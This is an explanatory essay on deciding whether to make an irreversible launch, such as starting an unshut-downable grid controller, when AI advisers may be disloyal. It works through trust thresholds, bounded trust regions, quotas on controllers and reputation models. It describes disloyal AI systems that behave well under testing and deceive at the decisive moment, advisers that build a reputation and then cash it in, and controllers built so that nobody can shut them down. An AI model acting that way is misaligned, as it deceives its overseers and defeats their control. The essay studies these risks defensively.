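# Deciding whether to launch when the systems you rely on may be disloyal

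## What makes this kind of launch decision hard?

A launch decision is a choice about whether to start something that nobody can call back. Examples include firing a missile, publishing an AI system that anyone can then copy, and giving a machine irrevocable control. People who face such choices rely more and more on automated systems to supply the facts, recommend a course or carry out the order. Decision theory has long had methods for choosing with imperfect instruments, but the problem changes when an instrument may be working against its user. Economists, philosophers, security engineers and AI researchers have each worked on a part of this problem.

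Suppose the director of an electricity agency must decide tonight whether to start a new system that will run the national grid. Once running, the system will hold the only keys to the switching stations, so nobody will be able to shut it down. Its designers reasoned that an attacker could turn off anything the staff could. Whether starting it is wise depends on more code and simulation results than any team could read in a year. A second automated system has analysed all of it, but the director's screen shows only its one-word conclusion, "launch". The director cannot retrace the analysis and has some reason to wonder whose purposes the second system serves.

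The second system is an adviser, which supplies information or a recommendation to the person who decides. The grid system would be a controller, which carries out decisions or chooses actions itself. Either kind of system is loyal if it works for the aims of the person who relies on it, and disloyal if it works against them. Calling a system loyal or disloyal implies nothing about feelings. Many papers use "aligned" and "misaligned" instead. A system can be disloyal because of how its developers trained it, because an intruder tampered with it, or because its owner wants something that the director does not.

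### Ignorance, malfunction and disloyalty

A launch recommendation could be wrong because the adviser lacked a fact it needed, or because a bug spoiled its analysis. The adviser could also have reached the right answer and reported the opposite, because a bad launch serves some other end. The recommendation on the screen would look the same in each case. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), a theoretical paper on using AI advice, starts from the problem that users of an opaque system may be unable to tell whether a recommendation is noisy, biased or actively harmful.

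Ignorance, malfunction and disloyalty call for very different remedies. More data cures ignorance. Repetition often cures malfunction, since a thermometer that misreads at random one time in a hundred will very rarely misread three times running. Some faults are harder to fix, such as sensors that fail in just the storms they were installed for, but a storm does not adapt to people's precautions. A disloyal adviser's errors can depend on what the director will do with the advice, so they come when they do the most damage, and the adviser can be faultless the rest of the time. More data may even make matters worse, because a system has to know the truth to mislead people reliably.

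Computer-security engineers have worked with this distinction for decades. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts an ordinary machine, where whatever can go wrong will, with one whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of messages that computers use to establish who is who. Even an exchange of two to five messages is hard to get right. Denning and Sacco proposed one such protocol in 1982, and it took until 1994 for Abadi to notice that it let the recipient of a message impersonate the sender.

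A large British bank made a simpler mistake when it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying the PIN to the account number. Honest customers would never have run into the flaw, but a thief with a card-encoding machine put other people's account numbers on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew their money. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* adds that an intelligent adversary, unlike a random fault, keeps trying to cause the worst failure at the worst time.

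### When "hold" is also an instruction to a machine

A director who distrusts an adviser can ignore it and hold, because its recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. Ignoring the system and holding may not work if it is a controller.

Anderson and Needham give an example from satellite television. When a subscriber stopped paying, the broadcaster sent a message over the air telling the decoder to disable the subscriber's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked this message, so the card kept working. The broadcaster's order failed because it had to pass through a component the broadcaster no longer controlled.

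Holding is safe, then, only if the order to hold takes effect. The director can reasonably count on that if the new grid system hasn't been installed yet. But if the system already runs half the grid in a trial, it has to carry out the order itself, and a disloyal system might not. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) makes a similar point about nuclear weapons and calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

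### The launch threshold

Leave the adviser aside for a moment and assume that holding works. Let p be the probability that launching is right, g the gain from a right launch and l the loss from a wrong one, and count holding as zero. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. For launching it is

p × g − (1 − p) × l

which is greater than zero exactly when

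p > l / (l + g).

The fraction on the right is the launch threshold. Launching has the higher expected value when the probability that it is the right choice exceeds this threshold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the stakes, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the director thinks the probability that launching is right is 0.8, and that a right launch gains 1 while a wrong one loses 99. The probability needed to justify launching is then 99/100, or 0.99. Although launching is probably right, its expected value is 0.8 − 19.8 = −19, so the director, with no advice to go on, holds.

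Irreversibility makes l larger. If the staff could spot a mistake and shut the system down after a loss of only 3, the threshold would drop to 3/4, and the same 0.8 would justify launching, with an expected value of 0.2. The formula also ignores that a director who holds tonight may be able to launch next week, knowing more, but can't reverse a launch. When delay does little harm, holding is therefore worth more than zero.

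In some launch decisions, holding can be catastrophic too. A commander who believes that enemy missiles are in flight, as a Soviet warning system falsely indicated in 1983, may expect to lose the means of responding by waiting. If h is the loss from holding when launching was right, the threshold becomes l / (l + g + h). With h also at 99, the threshold falls to 99/199, just under one half. Launching is still worth −19, but holding is now worth −79.2, so the director should launch. A disloyal adviser would then do the most damage by recommending a hold. The rest of this discussion keeps the value of holding at zero, so the danger is a wrong launch.

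### What a report does to the odds

Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds that launching is right after a report equal the odds before the report multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if launching is right divided by the probability of getting it if launching is wrong.

The director starts with a probability of 0.8 that launching is right, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose an ordinary sensor, which is correct 95 times in 100 whether or not launching is right, reads "launch". The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the odds rise to 76 to 1 and the probability to 76/77, or about 0.987. The director should still hold, because the threshold is 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and reaching it from 4 to 1 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by nearly 25. A sensor that is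 right 99 times in 100 is good enough, because its likelihood ratio of 99 raises the odds to 396 to 1.

An engineer can find both halves of that ratio by testing the sensor on a bench. The adviser knows the truth, but the director cannot tell whether it is loyal. A recommendation to launch proves that launching is right if the adviser is loyal, but it proves the opposite if the adviser is disloyal and recommends launching only when launching is wrong. Unlike the sensor's likelihood ratio, the adviser's depends on the probability of loyalty, a, which is how likely the director thinks the adviser is to be loyal. It also depends on what a disloyal adviser would report, which may depend in turn on how the director will interpret the report. This circularity is one reason to consider precommitment, which means fixing a rule in advance so that it is hard to depart from at the moment of decision.

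The director stands to lose far more by following a disloyal adviser than to gain by following a loyal one. If the adviser were known to be loyal, the director would launch only when launching was right, and would expect 0.8 instead of the zero from holding. That improvement is the value of information, which is how much better one expects to do by learning something before deciding. If the adviser always reported the reverse of the truth, a director who followed it would expect −19.8. The trust threshold is the probability of loyalty above which following the adviser beats ignoring it.

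### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

This arithmetic assumes that the director has a probability to put in. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. He kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot measure, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique." An insurer with ten thousand houses faces risk, but the director faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, because the system is the only one of its kind and the adviser recommending the launch may never have judged anything like it.

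Knight did not think the distinction always affects how people act. He observed that someone deciding a single case turns an opinion into a proportion of successes over many trials and treats it like any other probability. He also doubted that an intelligent person would regard any case as wholly isolated, except a decision that puts their whole fortune or their life at stake. The launch decision belongs with that exception. Knight's first remedy for uncertainty was to pool many cases so that their fluctuations partly cancel, but a director who gets one attempt at one grid has no other cases to pool.

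Decision-makers face deep uncertainty when they cannot give probabilities for what matters, or cannot agree on them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disputes over which model describes the system and how to value the outcomes. The agency could easily face all of these at once. Its engineers may disagree about how the grid behaves under heavy load, and therefore about the 0.8, while its board disagrees about whether a grid collapse is 99 times as bad as a good launch is good. The director's numbers are based on the assumption that these disagreements are settled. They also don't include a value for *a*, which is the hardest quantity to estimate. There are rules for choosing without probabilities, but they conflict with one another.

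### Relying on reasons one cannot check

People relied on conclusions they could not verify long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) described the case where a layman, B, has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim, p. B's reasons support the belief that A has done the necessary inquiry, but add nothing to the case for p itself. Hardwig argued that B is still rational to believe p, and would usually be less rational to work it out alone, because a layman's inquiry would be cruder than the expert's. Experts also depend on each other in this way. Hardwig's example is a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.

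On that view the director ought to defer. But Hardwig allowed an exception that applies to the director's problem. A layman may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig noted that such suspicions matter more for a layman than among experts, because experts can test a colleague's argument on its merits and will discover his bias, while a layman can't. The layman can ask other experts about the first one, but then he has to rely on them too.

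A longer chain can still be worth having if the second source is an independent check, meaning that its errors and possible corruption are not linked to those of the first. Two advisers that one company built from the same data may not be independent. A single fault or influence that defeats several checks at once is called a common-cause failure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes a speaker's reliability from their sincerity, and a hearer depends on both. Hardwig's defence of deference is mostly about reliability. He wrote that even a lesser expert will have a better opinion than the layman, which is a fair reason to defer provided the expert tells the layman what he actually thinks.

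*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trust, which is missing when sincerity is in doubt, from reliance. To trust people is to depend on their good will, but we can rely on their habits, fear or greed without trusting them. Kant's neighbours used his regular walk as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She was writing about people, but we can apply the distinction to machines without settling whether they have a will. A director who has watched an adviser give correct answers for years is in the same position as Kant's neighbours. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show whether the adviser ever gave those answers for the director's benefit.

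Baier also observed that customers can keep relying on a shop after a poisoning because new security guards frighten the poisoners. People can therefore rely on a party they don't trust, if something other than good will makes it behave. Her account also gives a reason to be wary of controllers. Entrusting something to someone means giving them discretion, and a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well.

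Recent experiments suggest that the loyalties of AI systems can shift while their information stays the same. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models on advice about an investment, varying two sentences in their instructions that said whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The reporting line biased the recommendations towards the supervisor's personal interests, though nobody had asked for that. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found that some AI systems specifically play down controversies about their own creators. Neither result amounts to sabotage, and biased business advice is very different from a false "launch", but these findings make it hard to assume that a competent system is also loyal.

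A high score also doesn't show the director that an adviser is loyal. Take two advisers that are each right in 99 cases out of 100, over many cases with the director's odds and stakes. The first makes its errors at random. Following it gains 0.792 from right launches and loses 0.198 through wrong ones, for an average of 0.594. The second errs only by recommending a launch when launching is wrong. Following it gains the full 0.8 and loses 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, for an average of −0.19, which is worse than never launching. A disloyal adviser with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when someone is testing it, could hide even better by answering every test question correctly and making its only error on the night of the launch.

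## How far should advice from a possibly disloyal system move the decision?

The director has a one-word recommendation and some doubt about the loyalty of the system that produced it. Dworczak and Smolin show how to combine the two. In their model a person must act under uncertainty, and an adviser knows something that she doesn't. With probability a the adviser is loyal and truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it can send any report at all. She knows a but has no idea what a disloyal adviser would send, so she scores each way of using the advice by

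a × (expected payoff if the reports are true) + (1 − a) × (lowest expected payoff that false reports could cause)

and picks the way with the highest score. The disloyal adviser in this calculation has the same information as the loyal one and anticipates how she will respond.

### Why extreme reports are the dangerous ones

The best rule has what Dworczak and Smolin call a trust region, a set of reports that the person takes at face value. When a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the adviser had sent the nearest report inside it. The nearest report is the trusted one she would lose least by acting on if the report she actually received were true. For a yes-or-no question, the trust region is a range of probabilities around the one she started with, so the adviser can move her belief only within that range.

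Suppose an operator at the electricity agency has to buy reserve power for tomorrow, from 0 (none) to 1 (the full amount). She will need either all of it or none, and as far as she knows the two are equally likely. Her loss is the square of the gap between what she buys and what she needs, so her best purchase equals the probability that she will need the reserve. A loyal adviser reports its own estimate of that probability, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the adviser has a 0.9 probability of being loyal, Dworczak and Smolin's formula for symmetric cases like this gives a trust region from about 0.24 to 0.76. The operator would then take a report of 0.6 at face value but treat a report of 0.99 as 0.76.

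The figure of 0.76 can be worked out from 1,000 such decisions, 900 with loyal advisers and 100 with disloyal ones. Loyal advisers send a report above 0.76 in about 215 cases, where the true probability averages 0.88. Disloyal advisers do the most damage by reporting a high number whenever the true probability is below one half, which happens in about 50 cases, where it averages 0.25. Across all 265 high reports the true probability averages 0.76, so the operator can treat a high report as a probability of 0.76. The operator can believe a moderate report completely, because disloyal advisers send only extreme reports, which do more harm than moderate falsehoods would.

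The region shrinks to 0.45–0.55 when a is 0.6 and widens to 0.08–0.92 when a is 0.99. The most extreme reports stay outside it unless a is 1. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that a radiology department could use a cancer-detection model this way. Doctors would accept the model's middling probabilities as given and treat a near-certain result as strong evidence, but would want a follow-up test or a second reading before treating it as conclusive.

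The operator may also have information of her own, perhaps a weather forecast. The best rule never requires her to distort it. She caps the adviser's report if necessary, then combines the two in the ordinary way. Dworczak and Smolin add that she would never do better by sharing her information with the adviser. A loyal adviser in their model reports the same thing either way, so only a disloyal one could use it.

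### How much trust makes advice worth having

If a is low enough, the trust region shrinks to a single point, the probability the person started with, and she ignores the adviser. With a yes-or-no question, this happens when a is one half, because the adviser is then equally likely to report the truth or its opposite, and its report tells her nothing about the answer.

When a is below one half, she can't reliably gain by doing the opposite of what the adviser recommends, because a disloyal adviser can defeat this strategy by sometimes telling the truth. If a were 0.3 and the adviser always knew the answer, a disloyal one would only have to report truthfully two times in seven for its reports to be true half the time overall, and she could then learn nothing from them.

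Advice needs less trust to be useful when a question has many possible answers. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in any one of ten substations, and a repair crew has time to inspect one. The adviser knows which substation is faulty and names one, but the probability a that the adviser is loyal is only 0.2. Even if a disloyal adviser never names the right substation, the one named has a 0.2 chance of being faulty, against 0.1 for one chosen at random. The crew should go where the adviser sends it, although the adviser is probably disloyal. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the trust needed for advice to have some value always lies between 1/n and 1/2, where n is the number of possible states of the world.

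That result assumes that all information is useful, meaning that any change in what the person believes would change what she does, at least slightly. This is true for the operator buying reserve power, but not for a director who can only launch or hold, because most changes in what she believes wouldn't change her decision.

### A launch leaves no room for partial trust

Dworczak and Smolin solve the case with two actions and no private information separately, and this is the case that fits the launch. Let G be the expected gain from launching in the cases where it is right, and L the expected loss from launching in the cases where it is wrong. With the director's numbers,

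G = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and L = 0.2 × 99 = 19.8.

Following a loyal adviser yields G. Following one that always reports the reverse of the truth yields −L, which is the worst a disloyal adviser can do. Following an adviser of unknown loyalty is therefore worth a × G − (1 − a) × L. Ignoring it means holding, which is worth zero, so following is better when

a > L / (L + G) = 19.8 / 20.6 = 0.961.

This is the director's trust threshold. Even when an adviser is loyal with probability 0.9, following it is worth 0.72 − 1.98 = −1.26.

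If G is greater than L, a director with no adviser would launch, which is worth G − L. Following the adviser is better than launching regardless of the advice only when a exceeds G / (L + G). The general threshold is max(L, G) / (L + G), which is never below one half.

The director should ignore the adviser below the threshold and do whatever it recommends above it. Tossing a coin to decide whether to follow the adviser would give her half of −1.26, which is still a loss. "Launch, with 99.9 per cent certainty" deserves no more weight than "launch", since a disloyal adviser can say either just as easily. In the reserve-power example, the operator could respond to a suspiciously strong report by buying a moderate amount, but the director can only launch or not launch. If the agency could start the new system in one small region and still switch it off, she would have a middle option, and partial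 trust would be useful again.

The threshold also follows from the odds. If a disloyal adviser always reports the reverse of the truth, a recommendation to launch has a likelihood ratio of a / (1 − a), the same as a reading from a sensor that is right with probability a. When a is 0.9, the ratio is 9, which raises the director's odds from 4:1 to 36:1. That is a probability of about 0.973, below the 0.99 she needs.

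So far we have assumed that a loyal adviser is never wrong. Suppose instead that it is right 99 times in 100 and errs at random. G falls to 0.594, L falls slightly to 19.594, and the trust threshold rises to 0.971, so the director must be more confident of the adviser's loyalty before launching on its advice. If a loyal adviser were right only 95 times in 100, the director should hold even if she were certain of its loyalty, for the same reason that the 95-per-cent sensor wasn't good enough.

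The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If the loss from a wrong launch were 9 instead of 99, L would be 1.8 and the trust threshold 0.69. An adviser with a at 0.9 would then be well worth following, with an expected value of 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. With a loss of 4, the threshold reaches its minimum of one half, because L equals G and the director has no reason of her own to prefer either course. With a loss of 3, it rises again to 0.57, because she would launch without advice and needs enough trust in the adviser to follow a recommendation not to. The threshold also depends on the director's own evidence. If she could raise her probability that launching is right from 0.8 to 0.95 on her own, the threshold at the original stakes would fall from 0.961 to 0.84.

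A director doesn't have to commit to this rule in advance. Dworczak and Smolin show that following it is still her best response after the advice arrives.

### Is a worst-case adversary too pessimistic?

One objection is that few disloyal systems would behave like a perfectly informed enemy. A developer might have trained the adviser to please whoever is asking. Its owner might earn a fee for every launch and not care how the grid performs afterwards. As Dworczak and Smolin acknowledge, most economists who study advisers that are only sometimes truthful assume something like this. In these economists' models, the untruthful adviser has a fixed goal, such as a sale, and harm to the listener is a side effect.

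How much this matters depends on the kind of disloyalty. The table covers five ways a disloyal adviser might behave. For each, it gives the trust threshold and the value of following the adviser when a is 0.9. The loss from a wrong launch is again 99.

| What a disloyal adviser does | Value of following it at a = 0.9 | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports the reverse of the truth | −1.26 | 0.961 |
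| Always recommends launching | −1.18 | 0.960 |
| Recommends launching or holding at random | −0.23 | 0.922 |
| Reports truthfully, except that it recommends one wrong launch in ten | 0.60 | 0.596 |
| Always recommends holding | 0.72 | 0 |

In this example, an adviser whose owner profits from launches is almost as dangerous as an enemy, so replacing one with the other barely changes the answer. Nearly all of the damage comes from launching when it is wrong, and both advisers always recommend launching in those cases. The enemy also blocks good launches, but losing those does little harm by comparison.

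The pessimism does matter in the last two rows. A director who holds because she fears the worst gives up 0.60 if a disloyal adviser would in fact have recommended only one wrong launch in ten. But to gain that 0.60, she would have to know that the adviser would not recommend the other nine, and her problem is that she doesn't know what purposes it serves.

Dworczak and Smolin defend worst-case reasoning on the grounds that it gives a guarantee that holds for any form of disloyalty. If a is 0.97, following the adviser is worth at least 0.18 on average, whether a disloyal one turns out to be malicious, greedy or broken. That seems a good reason to accept the pessimism when a mistake is permanent, and a weaker one when people can observe mistakes and correct them. However, the guarantee still depends on the director being right about a. It would be strange to be sure of the probability that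 a system is disloyal while knowing nothing about what it would do if it were.

### When the listener knows the adviser's bias

In the standard economic model of biased advice, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the listener knows exactly how the adviser is biased, unlike someone advised by a possibly disloyal system. The adviser also knows that the listener knows this.

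Suppose the right amount of reserve power is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the adviser knows it, and everyone knows that the adviser's owner prefers 0.1 more than the right amount. If the operator believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1 to each of them. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would add 0.2. The operator therefore can't trust an exact figure, but she can trust a suitably vague report. Suppose the adviser says only "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The operator buys the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the owner wants 0.4, which is halfway between those purchases, so both suit the owner equally well. The owner prefers the smaller purchase when the right amount is below 0.3 and the larger one when it is above, so the adviser has no reason to misreport.

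A known bias makes every report vaguer, whereas doubt about loyalty leaves moderate reports exact but limits how extreme a report can be. A director who knows that the adviser's owner earns a fee for each launch can discount a "launch" recommendation and take a "hold" seriously, but one who doesn't know which decision the adviser favours can't tell which way to correct. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) criticise economists' classic models of delegation for assuming, unrealistically in their view, that people know an AI system's bias.

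*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a decision-maker who treats each recommendation as an honest but noisy measurement and averages it with what she already believed. Unlike Crawford and Sobel's listener, she doesn't work out what the adviser stands to gain from each report. An adviser with its own target can therefore exaggerate just enough to bring her to it. This works even if she always consults a second AI system, provided the adviser can predict that system's answer and knows how much weight she gives to each source. Averaging, though a sensible response to noise, therefore offers little protection against an adviser that anticipates it.

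### Limiting what a controller sees and how often it acts

Dworczak and Smolin are cautiously optimistic about using AI advice in high-stakes settings, provided a person keeps the final say. A controller chooses the actions itself, so the person no longer has that say. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask in *Friend or Foe* what a person can still do before handing over the choice.

The example is a hospital deciding which patients should get a risky treatment. Each patient the treatment helps counts as +1, each patient it harms counts as -1, and each patient left untreated counts as 0. The hospital knows what share of a group would benefit but not which patients. An AI system can find out which ones from their records. The hospital can't tell whether the system uses those records well, but it can fix the share of patients to be treated and decide which records the system sees.

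If 60 per cent of a group would benefit and the hospital treats everyone, the result is certain to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per patient. If the hospital lets the system pick 60 per cent of the patients, a loyal system picks exactly those who would benefit, and the result is 0.6. A disloyal system first picks the 40 per cent who would be harmed, but it has to fill the rest of its quota, another 20 per cent of the group, with patients who would benefit, so the result is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Compared with treating everyone, relying on the system can raise or lower the result by up to 0.4.

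If the hospital plots its best case against its worst, its undominated options lie on a straight line from distrust to full reliance. The slope is −1 because the stakes are equal, so each improvement in the best case worsens the worst case by the same amount. No compromise on the line stands out. A hospital that puts more than half the weight on the best case should rely on the system fully, and one that puts less should not use it. When Fudenberg and Liang (2025) presented the first version of the paper, they described the exchange rate as the value of a correct treatment divided by the loss from an unneeded one, which would be a terrible rate at the director's stakes of 1 to 99.

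The quota limits the worst case. Without it, a disloyal system could treat only the 40 per cent of patients who would be harmed, for a result of −0.4. Quotas matter even more when the treatment would benefit few patients. If 10 per cent would benefit and the system may treat only 10 per cent, the worst result is −0.1, compared with −0.9 without a quota.

Limiting the records can improve the exchange rate. In the earlier group, where 60 per cent benefit, the hospital might withhold the most informative records, so that no patient's predicted chance of benefiting can exceed 0.8, and have the system treat 75 per cent of patients. In the best case, the remaining records separate the quarter of patients who have no chance of benefiting from the rest, who each have a chance of 0.8. A loyal system treats the rest and earns 0.45. A disloyal system treats the quarter who cannot benefit, but it must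 fill the other two-thirds of its quota with patients who have a 0.8 chance, so it still earns 0.05. Compared with treating everyone, the hospital could gain 0.25 or lose 0.15. Relying on the system now makes sense if the best case gets a weight above 0.375, rather than above one half.

That weight is not quite the same as *a*. Fudenberg and Liang's best case assumes that the system is loyal and that the records turn out to be as informative as possible, while their worst case assumes the opposite of both.

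A simpler safeguard, checking the system's output against facts the hospital already has, can fail. The first version of Fudenberg and Liang's paper has an example. The hospital knows that 40 per cent of patients need a treatment, and gives the system a test result that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 per cent. Everyone in the smaller group needs the treatment and nobody in the larger one does. A disloyal system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report agrees with what the hospital knows. The hospital then treats the larger group, where nobody needs the treatment.

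Fudenberg and Liang also find an order in which a cautious hospital should stop relying on the system. In their example, the treatment helps 52 per cent of patients aged 18 to 39, 70 per cent of those aged 40 to 75, and 10 per cent of those over 75. As the hospital gives more weight to the worst case, it stops relying on the system for the oldest group first and for the youngest last. When the base rate is close to one half, the hospital's own knowledge gives it little reason to prefer either choice, so the system's advice can help most. Similarly, the director's trust threshold is lowest when G equals L.

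None of this helps much with the launch itself. A quota works in the hospital because there are many patients, and a disloyal system that stays within the quota can't harm them all. The director has only one launch, so the quota would have to be none or all. The lesson applies earlier, when the agency is deciding how to build the controller. A system that may reroute only a few lines a day, using data that can't identify the most damaging ones, can do limited harm. The grid system's designers instead gave it permanent control of every switching station.

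### Delegating one kind of problem or every problem

Herrmann and colleagues explain why a controller with wide powers needs much more trust than an adviser answering one question. They compare a system with the person relying on it in three respects: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the options it has that she lacks.

In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob can first look into a second box, which rules out one of the three amounts. If he shared her values, his choices would earn her an average of 2.33. But Bob's own payoff from opening is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens a box she would leave shut if she had his information, and sometimes leaves shut one she would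 open. As a result, she averages 1.92 when he chooses. His information raises her average by 0.33, but his different values lower it by 0.42, so she should choose for herself. If his values were slightly closer to hers, or his information slightly better, she should let him choose.

Letting a system decide *every* problem is far more demanding than letting it decide one kind. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, if the possible problems are varied enough, a person can rationally delegate them all only if she would agree with the system's preferences between any two actions once she learned what it believes and values. This is because, wherever the two would disagree, the decision in some possible problem depends on that disagreement. Their proof assumes a system that acts consistently on definite beliefs and values, which real AI systems may not do. They argue that opaque systems only make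 the problem of delegation harder.

The director's decision involves both kinds of delegation. Consulting the adviser tonight means delegating one question, which requires trust of 0.961. Launching means delegating every later decision about the grid to a system with options the staff never had. Those extra options can justify handing over control, because even an unfriendly agent is worth using if its worst option is better than the person's best. They can also make the worst outcome much worse, which is an obvious risk with a controller that nobody can shut down. The director's 0.8 therefore has to include her doubts about the controller's loyalty as well as its code. If she considered only whether the software works, 0.8 is too high.

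### Can anyone supply a number for a?

All of these results take the probability of loyalty, or something like it, as an input. Dworczak and Smolin treat *a* as given and don't suggest a way to measure it. Fudenberg and Liang work out the best policy for every possible weight and leave the user to choose the weight. Herrmann and colleagues start from whatever the person already believes about the system's values.

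The director only needs to know whether a is above or below 0.961. If nobody at the agency would put a above 0.9, she can ignore the adviser without settling whether the right number is 0.6 or 0.85. At the lower stakes, where the loss from a wrong launch is 9, an agency that agreed only on a range from 0.75 to 0.95 could follow the adviser, because the whole range is above 0.69. If her experts disagree, she can use the average of their estimates, because the value of following the adviser is linear in a. For example, if half say 0.9 and half say 0.99, and she gives them equal weight, a is 0.945 and she should still hold.

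The formula is hard to apply near the threshold. Following the adviser is worth −0.23 when a is 0.95 and 0.18 when a is 0.97, and probably no one can estimate the loyalty of a new kind of system to within two percentage points. Higher stakes make the requirement stricter. If a wrong launch were worth −999, the trust threshold would be 0.996. The formula is therefore much more useful to the director for identifying when to disregard an adviser than for justifying a decision to follow one.

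The director also needs a to be the probability that the system is loyal about this launch, which could be well below any figure based on how it usually behaves. Dworczak and Smolin give the adviser one probability of loyalty that doesn't depend on whether launching is right. Fudenberg and Liang likewise treat a system as wholly loyal or wholly disloyal, and leave partial loyalty to future work. But a real system might serve the agency faithfully in every routine matter and serve its owner in the one decision the owner cares about. Records and tests are therefore harder to use as evidence for a.

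## Can a good record or a passed test show that a system is loyal?

Suppose the electricity agency has used its adviser for three years and has never known it to give bad advice. The director put *a* at 0.9 before she saw this record, and she needs 0.961 to follow the adviser tonight. Whether the record raises *a* that far depends on how a disloyal adviser would have behaved over the same three years.

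Let h be the probability that a disloyal adviser behaves well on any one occasion, and assume that a loyal one always does. If the occasions are independent, a disloyal adviser gets through n of them without a fault with probability hⁿ, which is h multiplied by itself n times. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of loyalty after n clean occasions:

a / (a + (1 − a) × hⁿ)

If a disloyal adviser would misbehave one time in ten, h is 0.9, and ten clean occasions raise the director's probability that the adviser is loyal from 0.9 to 0.963, which is just enough. If it would misbehave one time in a hundred, she needs 101 clean occasions. In both cases hⁿ has to fall below 4/11, or about 0.36. But if h is 1, hⁿ is also 1, and the probability stays at 0.9 however long the record is. Three years of perfect advice would then show that the adviser is competent, but would give her no evidence about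 whether it is loyal.

The value of h depends on what a disloyal adviser would gain by misbehaving on a given day compared with waiting.

### Why an enemy might behave like a friend

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she doesn't know. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells her the truth, or an enemy. Since anyone can claim to be a friend, the adviser has to earn credibility through conduct, by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information.

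An enemy therefore has to choose when to lie. Suppose it gains whatever the listener loses, and two decisions are coming up, the first with 1 at stake and the second with 99. If it lies about the first, it gains 1, but the listener finds out and ignores it from then on. If it tells the truth, it gives up 1 by helping the listener but keeps its chance to gain 99, so it does better by telling the truth. At the second decision, it has no later opportunity to protect, so it lies, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation.

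A listener who follows this reasoning knows that friends and enemies will both behave well while little is at stake, so h is 1 on all those occasions. The launch is the worst moment to rely on such a record, because it is the largest decision the adviser will ever influence. If the launch puts an unfriendly controller in permanent charge of the grid, a disloyal adviser may not need anyone's trust afterwards.

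In this theory, even an enemy does useful work while it is building a reputation. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can survive without binding contracts. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example, adapted from Kreps and Wilson, that shows how the listener's belief changes round by round.

A board has to fill a post five times. Each time it can appoint a safe candidate, who is always worth 0.5, or an abler one, who is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the abler candidate shares its aims. If it were filling the post only once, it would choose the safe candidate, because the abler one's expected value is only 1/3. With five rounds, however, an abler candidate who opposes the board's aims follows its policy for the first three so that he can keep the job.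 The board appoints him in each of those rounds and gets 1 each time.

The board's belief doesn't move during those three rounds. It remains at 1/3, because either kind of candidate would have done the same. In the fourth round the disloyal candidate follows the board's policy only half the time. If the board sees its own policy again, its belief rises to

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

So the board learns something from the one round in which a disloyal candidate might have revealed his disloyalty, but nothing from the three in which he never would have. In the last round he does as he likes. Salonen and Wiberg remark that the board is better off not knowing, since it could never have worked with a candidate it knew to be disloyal.

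That bargain suits the board because its five rounds matter equally, so it loses little from one bad round at the end compared with what it gains from the good rounds before. The director, however, would lose 99 from a bad last round.

### Quiet periods and growing confidence

People who rely on a good record usually change their behaviour as well as their beliefs. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models this for espionage. In each round, a target learns which of two conditions holds and sends a message about it. The target would rather send an accurate message, but doesn't know whether an enemy is secretly reading the messages. An enemy who can't read them always takes a neutral course, while one who can may act boldly on what he has learned, which reveals that he was reading them.

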